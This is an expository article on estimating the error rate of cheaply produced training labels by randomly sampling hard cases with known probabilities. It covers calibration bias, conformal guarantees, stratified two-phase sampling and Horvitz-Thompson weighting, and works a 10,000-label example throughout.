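# Random verification of hard cases with known sampling probabilities

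## Why calibration data leave out the hard cases

Random verification of hard cases is a procedure for measuring how often a cheap source of labels is wrong. It comes from survey sampling, the branch of statistics that estimates facts about a population from a part of it. A label here is any recorded judgement about an item, for example that an email is safe, that a solution to a maths problem is correct, or that a cited passage supports the sentence citing it. Developers train AI models on large numbers of labels, and experts are too slow and expensive to supply them all.

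The usual substitute is a *weak overseer*, a cheap source of labels such as a small model, a fixed rule or a non-expert. Some of its labels are wrong, so developers use a rule called a *gate* to decide which ones enter the training data, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. To choose the threshold and state an error rate for the accepted labels, they need a *calibration set* of items for which they already have trusted answers.

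Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, built a gate of this kind. Their weak overseer is a small language model that answers science questions, maths problems or chess puzzles. A second, much smaller network reads the model's internal activations and gives each answer a trust score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. For a candidate threshold θ, they take the n(θ) calibration items that score at least θ, find the share r̂(θ) with wrong labels, and compute

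U(θ) = r̂(θ) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n(θ) ).

The square root adds a margin for chance error in the calibration sample. For a threshold fixed in advance, the true error rate exceeds U(θ) with probability at most δ. The method then selects the most permissive threshold at which U(θ) stays within the tolerated error. With a tolerance of 10%, the threshold was 0.895, the gate kept 16.1% of the labels, and their error rate was below 10%. *HyPAC* (2026) describes a variant that also sets its threshold from a calibration set but sends the rejected items to an expert instead of discarding them.

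Uzunoğlu and colleagues specify that their bound holds under the calibration distribution, meaning for items like those in the calibration set.

### How items drop out

An item can enter a calibration set only if somebody has a trusted answer for it, and trusted answers are easiest to get for easy items. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained their scoring network on a large, widely available set of labelled maths problems because labelled data are limited for the harder competition problems they used to test the resulting models. The gap may be wider in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe research tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so nobody can directly measure an agent's performance on them. One of the two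 routes they consider is to train agents on tasks that are easier to supervise and rely on good performance carrying over to the harder ones.

Scarcity is one cause, but items are also lost when a team sets out to label everything. In *UrduMMLU*, Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave 17,565 Urdu exam questions without answer keys to pairs of annotators, and kept a question only if both chose the same answer and neither raised a doubt. That left 14,459. They dropped 1,611 questions because the annotators disagreed, 1,247 because someone flagged a problem, 243 because someone was unsure, and five because only one person had annotated them. This is sensible for a benchmark, since a question without a settled answer can't be used to score a model. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, likewise removes tasks that remain infeasible or ambiguous after review. But a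 gate that judges every exam question must also handle the contested ones, and a calibration set that leaves out almost 18% of the questions may be a poor guide to how the gate will perform on those.

Annotators tend to disagree on the items they are unsure about. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three annotators judged each of 150 pairs and rated their own confidence. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain and 0.270 on the rest. Filtering for agreement may therefore leave mostly easy items, but the size of this effect has to be measured for each filter. The automated filters in that study removed pairs on which the annotators had split, yet mean confidence rose by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2.

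Other items drop out because their outcomes are still pending, or because an earlier decision prevented anyone from seeing them. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) give the example of bail in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. A court learns whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only if it releases that defendant, so accuracy figures from released defendants alone may overstate how well a risk score works. A closely related problem in medicine is called verification bias. Of the 13 studies in the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, only seven linked women with negative screens to a cancer registry, and six counted only cancers found at screening. Cancers that the screen missed show up later, if at all, so the missing outcomes include the errors one wants to count. Forecasting questions that resolve early raise a similar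 problem.

Selection can bias calibration in either direction. In *When does conformal calibration need censoring weights?*, Yang and Zhao (2026) simulated studies in which subjects could suffer one of several kinds of failure before a fixed date, but some left too early for their outcome to be known. They calibrated only on subjects with known outcomes and aimed for prediction sets that contain the truth 90% of the time. The sets contained it 87.2% of the time in one design and between 90.5% and 93.8% in others. *Easy-case selection bias* is the narrower problem that arises when items enter the calibration set because they were easy to check. If the weak overseer errs more often on hard items, as it normally would, this bias makes the labels look better than they are.

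### What a distribution-free guarantee assumes

Many gates come with a guarantee that holds for any data distribution, which sounds like protection against calibration data that leave out the hard cases. Most of these guarantees rest on conformal prediction, a family of methods that sets thresholds by ranking.

Suppose a user wants a gate that catches at least 90% of wrong labels. They take 99 labels known to be wrong, sort their trust scores from low to high, set the threshold at the 90th score, and reject any label that scores at or below it. If a new wrong label comes from the same population as those 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among the sorted scores. Ninety of those positions are below the threshold, so the gate catches the new label with probability 90%, whatever the distribution of the scores.

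That is all "distribution-free" means. The claim that the new item is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ordering rests on an assumption called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 100 items leaves their joint probabilities unchanged. This assumption fails if the 99 earlier items were blatant mistakes and the new one is a plausible mistake, because its score will tend to land near the top of the ordering or beyond it. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) states that the guarantee no longer holds without exchangeability. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), exchangeability is enough for a guarantee that averages over possible calibration sets, but a guarantee about the particular set in hand requires independent draws from a single distribution.

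*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that limits how often an email filter acts against legitimate messages. The paper acknowledges that its confirmed-legitimate examples are not a random sample, because an email is included only if the system cleared it, an analyst reviewed it or a customer vouched for it. It tries to compensate by matching visible features of the calibration and test emails, which helps only to the extent that those features capture what makes an email hard. If the calibration and deployment distributions differ by a total variation distance of ε (the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event), the promised error rate rises from α to α + ε.

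Coverage can fall far below its target when the population changes. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney disease, four of five models met a 90% coverage target on patients from the dataset used for calibration. On a different cohort, chosen as a stress test, coverage fell below 25% for all five. Most changes of population will be less abrupt than this one.

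### Ten thousand labels

Suppose a weak overseer labels 10,000 items. It mislabels 2% of the 8,000 easy items, which makes 160 errors, and 30% of the 2,000 hard items, which makes 600. The true error rate is 7.6%, but the user doesn't know this. They tolerate an error rate of 5%, or 500 wrong labels. Their calibration set contains only easy items, because those were the ones with trusted answers, so they measure an error rate of 2% and accept all 10,000 labels. They then train on 760 wrong labels, 260 more than they meant to allow.

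A cautious user might ask for a larger calibration set. If the additional items are also easy, and the observed error rate stays at 2%, this is what happens:

| Easy items checked | Approximate 95% interval | Upper bound U, with δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.6% to 3.4% | 8.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% to 2.9% | 5.9% |
| 2,000 | 1.4% to 2.6% | 4.7% |
| 4,000 | 1.6% to 2.4% | 3.9% |

None of the intervals contains 7.6%, and each is narrower than the one before. In the last column, which uses the formula from *Trust Functions*, more checking leads to a worse decision. With 1,000 items the upper bound is still above 5%, so a user who relies on it keeps the gate shut. That is the right decision, but for a reason unrelated to the hard items. With 2,000 items the bound drops below 5%, and the user wrongly opens the gate. Checking all 8,000 easy items would eliminate sampling error and give exactly 2%.

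*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) reports that larger calibration sets made the error rate of its gate vary less from one draw to the next. But the estimate still centers on the value implied by the items selected for calibration. Survey researchers have met the same problem. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, examined a Facebook-based survey with about 250,000 responses a week. By late May 2021, according to Harvard (2021), the survey put vaccine uptake at 70% when the official figure was 53%. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng calls this the big data paradox, because more data shrink the confidence interval without reducing the bias.

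The inequality that Bista and colleagues use shows what the user can conclude from easy items alone. A fifth of the 10,000 items are of a kind absent from the calibration set, so ε is 0.2, and adding it to the 2% error rate gives an upper bound of 22%. The bound has to be about this high because the calibration set holds no information on the hard labels. If all of them were wrong, the overall error rate would be 21.6%.

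### A threshold tuned on easy negatives

The example uses invented numbers, but Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on real data in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*. They studied AI systems that read scientific papers and write answers with citations. A small model, the verifier, scores each citation from 0 to 1 for how likely the cited passage is to support the claim. A gate then flags a citation for review if it scores at or below a threshold.

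They used the ranking argument above to set the threshold on 1,375 unsupported citations from a benchmark of questions about research papers. These were easy negatives. Each paired a claim with a different passage from the same paper, and the verifier gave them a mean score of only 0.20. A threshold of 0.42 caught 90% of them, and the catch rate held up on items set aside for testing. They applied the same threshold to 71 claims from another benchmark, SciFact, where human annotators had found that the evidence was on topic but didn't support the claim. These claims had a mean score of 0.50, and the threshold caught 37% of them. A threshold that caught 98% of the easy negatives still caught only 61% of the hard ones.

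With only 71 items, the 95% interval for the 37% runs from 26% to 48%, still far below 90%. A stronger objection is that the hard set may be too hard. Its passages contradict the claim while sharing its subject, and Goo and colleagues treat it as close to a worst case, with real mis-citations somewhere between the two sets. The sets also come from different benchmarks, so some of the drop may reflect the change of source rather than difficulty. The 90% figure is still not usable for a deployed system, and finding the right figure requires checking that system's own citations.

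To catch 90% of the hard negatives again, the gate needed a threshold of 0.83, at which it would flag about 46% of citations. At the original threshold it flagged between 2.5% and 6.1%, depending on the system. With so many more citations going to review, the weak overseer saves much less work than it seemed to, and the remedy may be a better verifier.

Goo and colleagues advise users to recalibrate on at least 200 citations from the system they mean to deploy. The general advice is sound, but their step-by-step instructions are to label *flagged* citations, which, taken literally, would reintroduce the bias. If the old gate flags only citations that score 0.42 or less, unsupported citations that score higher never get a label. Every unsupported citation in the new calibration set then scores 0.42 or less, so the new threshold cannot rise above the old one.

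The user can correct this by selecting hard items for checking at random, instead of by how easy they are to check or by the gate's output. From a list of all 10,000 items, the user draws some of the 2,000 hard ones, with chances fixed and recorded before the draw. The user then gets the best available verdict, meaning a trusted answer from an expert, a panel, a proof or a later event, on every item drawn, including those that are slow or contentious to settle. Because the chances are known, each hard item in the sample represents a known number of others, and the user can weight the verdicts to estimate the error rate for the whole list. If the user drew one hard item in ten, the sample of 200 would contain about 60 wrong labels, representing about 600 among the 2,000, which already exceeds the 500 errors the user can tolerate across the list. Some items may remain unsettled despite every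 available effort, but the random draw lets the user estimate roughly how many.

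## Listing the items and scoring their difficulty

To draw hard items at random, the user needs a list of all the items and a quick way to tell which ones are hard. Statisticians call this *two-phase sampling*. They take a quick measurement on every item, then a more demanding one on a random subsample, with sampling rates that depend on the first measurement. Lumley (2019), in *Two-phase sampling*, gives the example of a study of a rare kidney cancer in children. The local hospital reads every child's tumour tissue, and the study's central pathologist, who is much more accurate, reads a subsample. One of Lumley's designs gets the central reading for every child who relapsed or had a bad local reading, and for 379 of the other 3,207 children.

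### Building the frame

The complete list of items is the *frame*. It should match the population of items the gate will be used on, so the user first decides which source of items, period and version of the weak overseer the error rate should describe. If the items keep changing, a sample of last month's items is a poor guide to next month's. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) split a microscope slide of pancreas tissue into 206 regions and found that the mix of cell types shifted from region to region, sometimes abruptly. Its method draws a fresh sample from every batch.

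The user then lists every item in the rawest record available, usually the unfiltered log of requests to the overseer. The list includes items with no usable label because the overseer refused, timed out or returned something unreadable. These items are easy to leave out. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied how often AI judges make the same mistakes, and used only the items on which all ten judges gave a usable decision. That left 1,133 of 1,195 items in one dataset and 635 of 800 in another. The study needed a full set of votes for its question, but an error rate based on those 635 items would ignore about a fifth of the dataset. The missing items may well reach a gate later, when someone reruns the failed requests. In the running example, all 10,000 items have labels. If the log held another 300 without labels, the user would add them to the frame as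 a separate group.

Next, the user gives each item a difficulty score and sorts the items into *strata*, groups that each share one sampling rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) divides a judge's confidence scores so that each stratum has the same number of items. Too many strata leave too few verdicts in each. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) had 100 labels for one dataset, and ten score bins per task group produced 40 strata, 30 of which got only two labels each. Five bins per group gave more accurate estimates. The running example needs only two strata. Suppose the user calls an item hard if the overseer's confidence is below 0.9 or a second model gives a different label, and that this rule picks out the 2,000 hard items.

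Finally, before the draw, the user saves and freezes the list, the scores, the strata boundaries, the sampling rates and the code for the draw. The rates may depend on anything the user knows at this stage, but not on the verdicts. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used a fixed script and random seed for its draw, and gave its experts sheets that showed neither the model's name nor the AI judge's label.

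### Choosing a difficulty score

A good score ranks items by how likely the weak overseer is to be wrong. The overseer's own confidence is often free, since many models report a probability with each label. A second model can also score the items cheaply. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, asked six models to find errors in AI-written text. At the prices they paid, scoring 10,000 items would cost between 10 and 34 cents with the cheapest model, depending on the type of error, and between $21 and $41 with the most expensive, gpt-6-sol. Ranking by confidence won't flag the errors that a model is sure about. Gpt-6-sol was at least 90% confident in 88% of its decisions, and those decisions contained 69% of its errors. Another model, clef, made only 10% of its errors at that level of confidence, but it was that confident in only a quarter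 of its decisions, so a 90% cut-off would put about three quarters of the items in the hard stratum.

*Disagreement among judges* multiplies the cost by the number of judges and misses the errors they share. Hossain and colleagues account for shared errors by calculating an effective number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ at 0.21, their ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were more accurate, but with ρ at 0.56 they were equivalent to 1.4. Adding five weaker judges to six strong ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8.

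The *length of a model's reasoning* takes no extra work to obtain if the log keeps it. In *U-Space* (2026), the median length for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times that for right ones, depending on the benchmark, but the two distributions overlapped too much for length to show whether any single answer was right. The relationship between length and accuracy also varies by model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted four models' attempts at competition maths problems by length. In the longest tenth, DeepSeek-R1 was right 44% of the time and a small model trained on its outputs was right 24% of the time. Qwen3 was right 84% of the time, more often than in most of the shorter tenths.

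Scoring by *topic* takes little extra work if the items already have subject tags, and it can reveal weaknesses that a difficulty rating misses. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a study of French trivia questions, models answered 60% of the beginner questions correctly and 48% of the expert ones. But on their weakest topics, they did little better than guessing at every level, whereas human accuracy fell gradually. A user needs some trusted answers to identify the weak topics, and a topic tag can't separate hard items from easy ones within a topic.

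A *reviewer's quick triage* takes the most time. At ten seconds an item, 10,000 items would take about 28 hours. The reviewer may also flag the wrong items, because people and models find different things hard. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test on Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the items that more people got right, but GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 72.5% of the 43 items on which all three human judgments were wrong. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI grading of short answers, found no reliable link between how well human graders agreed on a question and how well the models graded it. Triage also has to happen before the strata are formed. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), raters marked questions as easy, medium or hard while they judged the answers, which is too late. The study instead formed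 its strata by checking whether any of five models had reproduced the reference answer word for word, which needs no human judgment.

Since these scores miss different errors, a sensible default is to call an item hard if any of two or three easily computed scores flags it, as the rule in the running example does. That rule still leaves 160 wrong labels in the easy stratum, which are the ones the overseer was confident about and the second model repeated.

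### What a poor score costs

A poor score leaves more errors in the easy stratum, but it doesn't bias the estimate. Suppose the user draws item i with inclusion probability πᵢ and, if its label is wrong, counts it as 1/πᵢ errors. Over many repeated draws, a mislabeled item would appear in a share πᵢ of them, so on average it would count as πᵢ × 1/πᵢ = 1 error. This holds however πᵢ was set, provided it is above zero. If πᵢ is zero, the item is never drawn, and no weight can correct for that. Lumley advises picking the most interesting people in any way one likes, "as long as everyone has a chance of being chosen".

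What the user loses is precision. Suppose they pay for 400 verdicts, and compare a good score with a useless one that assigns items to the two strata at random:

| How the user draws 400 items | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 10,000 | 7.6% | 1.3 points |
| 200 from each stratum, good score | 7.6% | 1.0 points |
| 200 from each stratum, useless score | 7.6% | 1.5 points |

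Using the useless score is less precise than using no score because half the budget goes to a fifth of the items for no reason. Matching the precision of the good score would take about 900 verdicts.

Liu, Zou and colleagues found the same pattern in datasets that already had a human judgment for every item. When they shuffled the scores and sampled all strata at the same rate, the estimates were about as accurate as with no strata. Basing the sampling rates on the judge's apparent uncertainty was riskier. Across 19 question-answering systems, using these rates cut the mean squared error by up to 49.5% or raised it by up to 71.7%. In the worst case, the top stratum's share fell from 25 labels to five because the judge was almost certain that its answers were supported by their sources, although human raters had found 23% of them unsupported.

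In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) report an election survey in which sampling by poor uncertainty scores was less precise than uniform sampling, although the 90% confidence intervals still contained the truth about 90% of the time. Their remedy is to mix the score-based rates with a uniform rate. With 400 verdicts for 10,000 items, the uniform rate is 4%, so an equal mix gives every item at least a 2% chance of selection. This minimum matters because very small probabilities create very large weights, as *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) explains. A wrong label with a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection is nearly always absent from the sample but counts as 1,000 errors when it appears, so the estimate is right on average but seldom close to the true value.

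### Errors among items that look easy

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) show in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* how many errors a user can miss by skipping the easy items, even though errors are rare among them. They asked GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from four finance datasets, with each question in its original form and in three variants, for example with the options reordered or the wording changed. They scored the agreement among the answers from 0 to 1. Many teams use a consistency filter when they have no trusted answers, and here it would certify an answer if its agreement was at least 0.8.

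The filter certified 89.7% of 23,170 cases. Of the certified answers, 5.8% were wrong, against 33.7% of the rest, so consistency is a useful difficulty score. But the certified set was so large that it still contained 1,213 of the 2,014 errors (60%). In 77.7% of those 1,213 cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Requiring perfect agreement reduced certified errors only from 5.24% to 5.05% of all cases. Comparing the two models didn't solve the problem either, since they shared 159 of these errors, compared with about 45 expected if they had failed independently.

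The study covers only finance, and many of its cases reuse the same question, so the share will differ elsewhere. In the running example it is 21%, or 160 errors out of 760. But if the 10,000 labels split as the study's answers did, about 350 uncertified items and 520 certified ones would have wrong labels. A user who verified every uncertified item and nothing else would count about 350 errors, conclude that the total was below the limit of 500, and accept a set with about 870.

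Items that look easy therefore need a sampling rate above zero, though it can be low. Zhang, Huang and Jin send a random 10% of every batch to an expert, including cells whose labels the model would have accepted on its own. In their tests, the error rate stayed below the 10% target while up to 70% of the cells went without expert review.

### Why checked items can't vouch for unchecked ones

No analysis of the checked items can replace these checks. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this for filters that decide which documents a person will review, for instance in a lawsuit. Such a filter may leave relevant documents in the excluded pool, which is everything it doesn't pass on. The proof also applies to wrong labels if we treat the items that the user never checks as the excluded pool.

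Suppose a procedure uses verdicts from the included pool to compute an upper limit on the errors in the excluded pool, and this limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ whatever the truth is. If every label in the excluded pool were wrong, the limit would have to cover the entire excluded pool with probability at least 1 − δ. The procedure would get the same data from the included pool however many of the excluded labels were wrong, so its limit must be just as high in every case. This is why the easy items alone gave an upper bound of about 22% in the running example.

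Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also work out how many excluded items an audit must check. Suppose the pool has N₀ items and the user wants to certify that fewer than m are wrong. The audit may certify wrongly with probability at most δ, and it must succeed with probability at least 1 − β if no label is wrong. In that error-free case, it has to check on average at least

(1 − β − δ) × N₀ / m

items from the pool, however cleverly it chooses them. To see why, hide m errors at random in the pool. An audit that checks T items finds one of them with probability at most mT/N₀, so a short audit will usually find nothing and certify a bad pool.

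For the 8,000 easy items, with m = 100, δ = 5% and β = 10%, the minimum is 68 checks. A simple random sample of 237 items is enough if every label in it is correct. In the running example, the sample would contain about five wrong labels, so the user could not certify the pool. This is the right result, because the pool has 160 wrong labels, which is more than m.

The theorem assumes no relation between the two pools. A user may add the plausible assumption that easy labels are wrong less often than hard ones, but this doesn't help much. If 30% of the hard labels are wrong, there could still be up to 2,400 errors among the easy ones. A tighter limit requires evidence about the easy items, most obviously from a random sample of them.

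### Common mistakes and their signs

The first check is whether anyone dropped items before listing them. A sampling frame with fewer rows than the raw log suggests that someone did, as does a frame in which every item has a clean label.

Redrawing the strata after seeing the verdicts is harder to spot, because it can look like tidying up. Suppose the user checks 200 easy items, each of which represents 40, and finds four wrong labels, which represent 160 errors. Someone then decides that those four items were hard all along and moves them to the hard stratum, where each sampled item represents ten. The four now represent only 40 errors, so the estimated total number of errors falls from 760 to 640. Regrouping items for a report is harmless if each keeps its original weight. The warning signs are a strata file dated later than the first verdict and sampling rates that nobody can reproduce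 from the frozen list.

Using the same verdicts to design a rule and to certify it is a subtler mistake. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that even learning whether a rule passed or failed reveals information, so a redesigned rule needs either fresh verdicts or a repeated-testing procedure that was fixed in advance. When Liu, Zou and colleagues used a first round of labels to set the sampling rates and then pooled those labels into the final estimate, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

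If reviewers can decline items or swap them for others, an item's chance of getting a verdict no longer matches the probability the user recorded. An item that every reviewer would decline has no chance of a verdict, whatever its π. Missing verdicts concentrated in one kind of item are a sign of this problem. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risk, drew 251 items for human labelling and kept 243. Seven of the eight it dropped came from one of its three labelling tasks, classifying the agent's type of action. The user should keep declined or swapped items in the sample and record their verdicts as missing, without drawing replacements.

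## Drawing the sample and weighting the verdicts

Once the list, strata and sampling rates are fixed, the user can draw the sample. In the running example, they can obtain 600 verdicts. They draw 200 of the 2,000 hard items, giving each an inclusion probability π of 0.1, and 400 of the 8,000 easy items, giving each a π of 0.05. They sample hard items at twice the rate because they expect more errors among them, and the weights later correct for this imbalance.

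### Two ways to draw

One way is to decide on each item separately, which statisticians call Poisson sampling. The computer gives every item a random number between 0 and 1 and selects the item if the number is below the item's π. Each item can have its own π, and the list can still be growing, since the decision on one item doesn't depend on how many others there are. But the sample size varies. Here it would average 600 with a standard deviation of about 24, so the user could easily end up paying for 630 verdicts.

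A stratified draw of fixed size avoids this. The computer sorts the hard items by their random numbers and takes the first 200, then takes the first 400 easy items in the same way. Each hard item still has a 200/2,000 = 0.1 chance of being selected, but the selections are no longer independent, because each item selected leaves one fewer place for the others. This method requires a complete list of the items.

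With either method, the user can set π to 1 for items important enough that they should always be selected. Business surveys usually do this for the largest companies because a small percentage of businesses accounts for much of the economic activity, as Neusy, Beaumont and colleagues explain in *Non-response follow-up for business surveys* (2022). An item with a π of 1 has a weight of 1, so it represents only itself.

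The log should let someone else repeat the whole calculation. For every item in the frame, drawn or not, it should record the identifier, the stratum, the initial label, π and the random number. For each drawn item, it should also record the verdict, its date, who gave it, and the selection probability at any second stage. π is the most important entry, because without it nobody can tell how many items a verdict represents. Keeping the random numbers also makes it easy to enlarge a Poisson sample. If the user raises π for hard items from 0.1 to 0.15 and reuses the numbers, the new sample contains the old one plus about 100 more items. The decision to enlarge the sample should not depend on the verdicts so far.

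### The Horvitz-Thompson estimator

The standard way to weight the results comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson. Let yᵢ be 1 if label i is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let ξᵢ be 1 if the draw selects item i and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated number of wrong labels is

T̂ = Σᵢ ξᵢ yᵢ / πᵢ.

The sum runs over the whole list, but items outside the sample contribute zero, so the user needs verdicts only on the items drawn. Dividing T̂ by the number of items on the list gives the error rate.

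As explained earlier, each mislabeled item counts as one error on average. In symbols, E[ξᵢ] = πᵢ, so the average of T̂ over all possible draws is the true total, which is what it means for an estimator to be unbiased:

E[T̂] = Σᵢ E[ξᵢ] yᵢ / πᵢ = Σᵢ yᵢ.

The proof treats every yᵢ as a fixed number. Unlike a conformal guarantee, it relies only on randomness that the user creates with the draw, and it makes no assumption about where the items came from or how the weak overseer behaves. It requires a π above zero for every item and a verdict on every item drawn.

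The estimates still vary from one draw to the next, with variance

Var(T̂) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ) yᵢyⱼ / (πᵢπⱼ),

where πᵢⱼ is the probability that the draw selects both i and j, and πᵢᵢ is simply πᵢ. With independent draws, πᵢⱼ = πᵢπⱼ for any two different items, so only the terms with i = j remain:

Var(T̂) = Σᵢ yᵢ² (1 − πᵢ) / πᵢ.

For a stratified draw of fixed size, the same general formula simplifies to

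Var(T̂) = Σₕ Nₕ² (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) Sₕ² / nₕ,

where stratum h has Nₕ items, nₕ of them in the sample, and Sₕ² is the variance of y within the stratum. For an error rate of p, Sₕ² is very nearly p(1 − p). The factor 1 − nₕ/Nₕ reduces the variance as the sample approaches the whole stratum, and it reaches zero when the user has checked everything.

### Working the example

Suppose the user makes a fixed-size draw and the experts find exactly as many errors as one would expect on average:

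| Stratum | Items | π | Drawn | Found wrong | Weight | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2,000 | 0.10 | 200 | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| Easy | 8,000 | 0.05 | 400 | 8 | 20 | 160 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 600 | 68 | | 760 |

The weighted estimate is 760/10,000, or 7.6%. Without weights, the estimate would be 68/600, or 11.3%, which is higher because hard cases make up a third of the sample but only a fifth of the list. Treating the 600 as a simple random sample would give a 95% interval of 8.8% to 13.9%, which excludes the true rate.

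The user estimates Sₕ² from the verdicts to calculate the standard error. The hard stratum contributes 2,000² × 0.9 × 0.211 / 200, or about 3,800, to the variance, and the easy stratum contributes 8,000² × 0.95 × 0.01965 / 400, or about 2,990. The square root of the sum is 82 wrong labels, or 0.82 percentage points of the list. The approximate 95% interval, 6.0% to 9.2%, is well above the 5% that the user can tolerate, but a decision about the gate calls for a more careful confidence limit. The eight errors in the easy stratum account for 44% of the variance. Each moves the estimate by 0.2 points, so finding six or ten would have changed it by 0.4 points.

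Independent draws at the same rates would have a larger standard error, 0.92 points, because the sample size varies. If the draw selected 215 hard items and 64 had wrong labels, the estimate would be 640 errors, as though the stratum had 2,150 items. Since the user knows that it has 2,000, they can calculate 2,000 × 64/215 ≈ 595 instead. This adjustment introduces a bias that is negligible in samples of this size, and it recovers nearly all the precision of a fixed-size draw.

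### Following up people who did not answer

Survey researchers already use this approach for people who are hard to reach. In 1946, Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a design for surveys that start with a mailed questionnaire. Mail is cheap, but many people don't reply, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Their design keeps the mailed answers, draws a random subsample of the people who didn't reply, and sends interviewers to that subsample. Each person interviewed then represents several others who didn't reply. Houseman notes in *Statistical Treatment of the Nonresponse Problem* that the design saves the most money when many people answer by mail and interviews cost far more than postage.

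Since the original mailing goes to a sample, a person in the follow-up has passed through two random selections. If π₁ is the chance of selection in the first phase and π₂ is the chance of selection in the second phase for someone eligible for it, the chance of passing both is π₁π₂, so the person's weight is 1/(π₁π₂). The weighted total remains unbiased even though π₂ depends on what happened in the first phase. If y is the person's value, averaging over the second draw turns y/(π₁π₂) into y/π₁ for everyone in the first sample, and averaging over the first draw turns that into y.

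The same design can save expert time on labels. Suppose a panel of non-specialists can settle 140 of the 200 hard items in the sample, but not the other 60, and finds 30 wrong labels among the 140. The user draws 30 of the 60 unsettled items at random and pays a specialist to examine them. Each item drawn has a weight of 10 × 2 = 20. If the specialist finds 15 wrong labels, the estimate for the hard stratum is 30 × 10 + 15 × 20 = 600. A user who discarded the 60 unsettled items would estimate only 429 wrong labels, from an error rate of 30/140. Sending the specialist half of the 60 instead of all of them raises the standard error from 0.82 to 0.91 points.

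When an item contains several judgements, it is easy to overlook that choosing one to check is another sampling step. If an expert checks one randomly chosen claim in an answer with four claims, that claim has a quarter of the answer's probability of selection and needs four times the answer's weight. Similarly, the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, interviews one person per household. Smith (2006), in *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey*, therefore multiplies each person's weight by the number of adults in the household.

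That survey also used the Hansen-Hurwitz design. After about ten weeks, it had 2,162 completed interviews and 2,171 people who had not answered but might still do so. It kept a random 1,086 of them, gave each double weight, and stopped pursuing the other 1,085. Another ten weeks or so brought the total to 2,812 interviews. The people interviewed in the second phase were more likely to have a college degree, a full-time job and a high income, and to live in a large city, so a survey that stopped after ten weeks would have had too few people like them. They did not differ significantly in gender, race or marital status.

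A small random follow-up can represent a large group. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a mail survey of nurses in two US states, with response rates of only 27% and 39%. The researchers worried that the roughly 53,000 nurses who replied were unusual, so they drew a random 1,300 of the roughly 115,000 who had not and offered them money and a shorter questionnaire. More than 90% answered. The US Census Bureau uses a similar sequence of mail, telephone and home visits for its American Community Survey. According to Smith, the subsample visited at home in two years of trials represented 36% of the full sample.

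The first phase must end before the second begins. Neusy and colleagues warn that if mailed answers keep arriving after the follow-up draw, the two sets of answers become hard to combine without extra assumptions. A user who sends unsettled labels to a specialist should therefore end the panel's work first. Hansen and Hurwitz also assumed that everyone in the follow-up would answer, which Neusy and colleagues consider unrealistic today. The weight of 2 in the General Social Survey makes up for the people the survey stopped pursuing, but not for those it pursued without success.

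### Known and estimated probabilities

All the probabilities so far are known because the user chose them. When people or circumstances decide which items get a verdict, the analyst has to estimate the probabilities instead. Houseman describes a 1949 attempt by Alfred Politz and Willard Simmons to correct for people who are seldom at home. Their interviewers visited each address once and asked whoever answered whether they had been at home at five other randomly chosen times. Someone who had been at home on two of the six occasions, counting the interview, got a weight of 6/2 = 3. The idea is sound, but six occasions give only a rough estimate of how often a person is at home. People who are never at home during interviewing hours also have no chance of being included.

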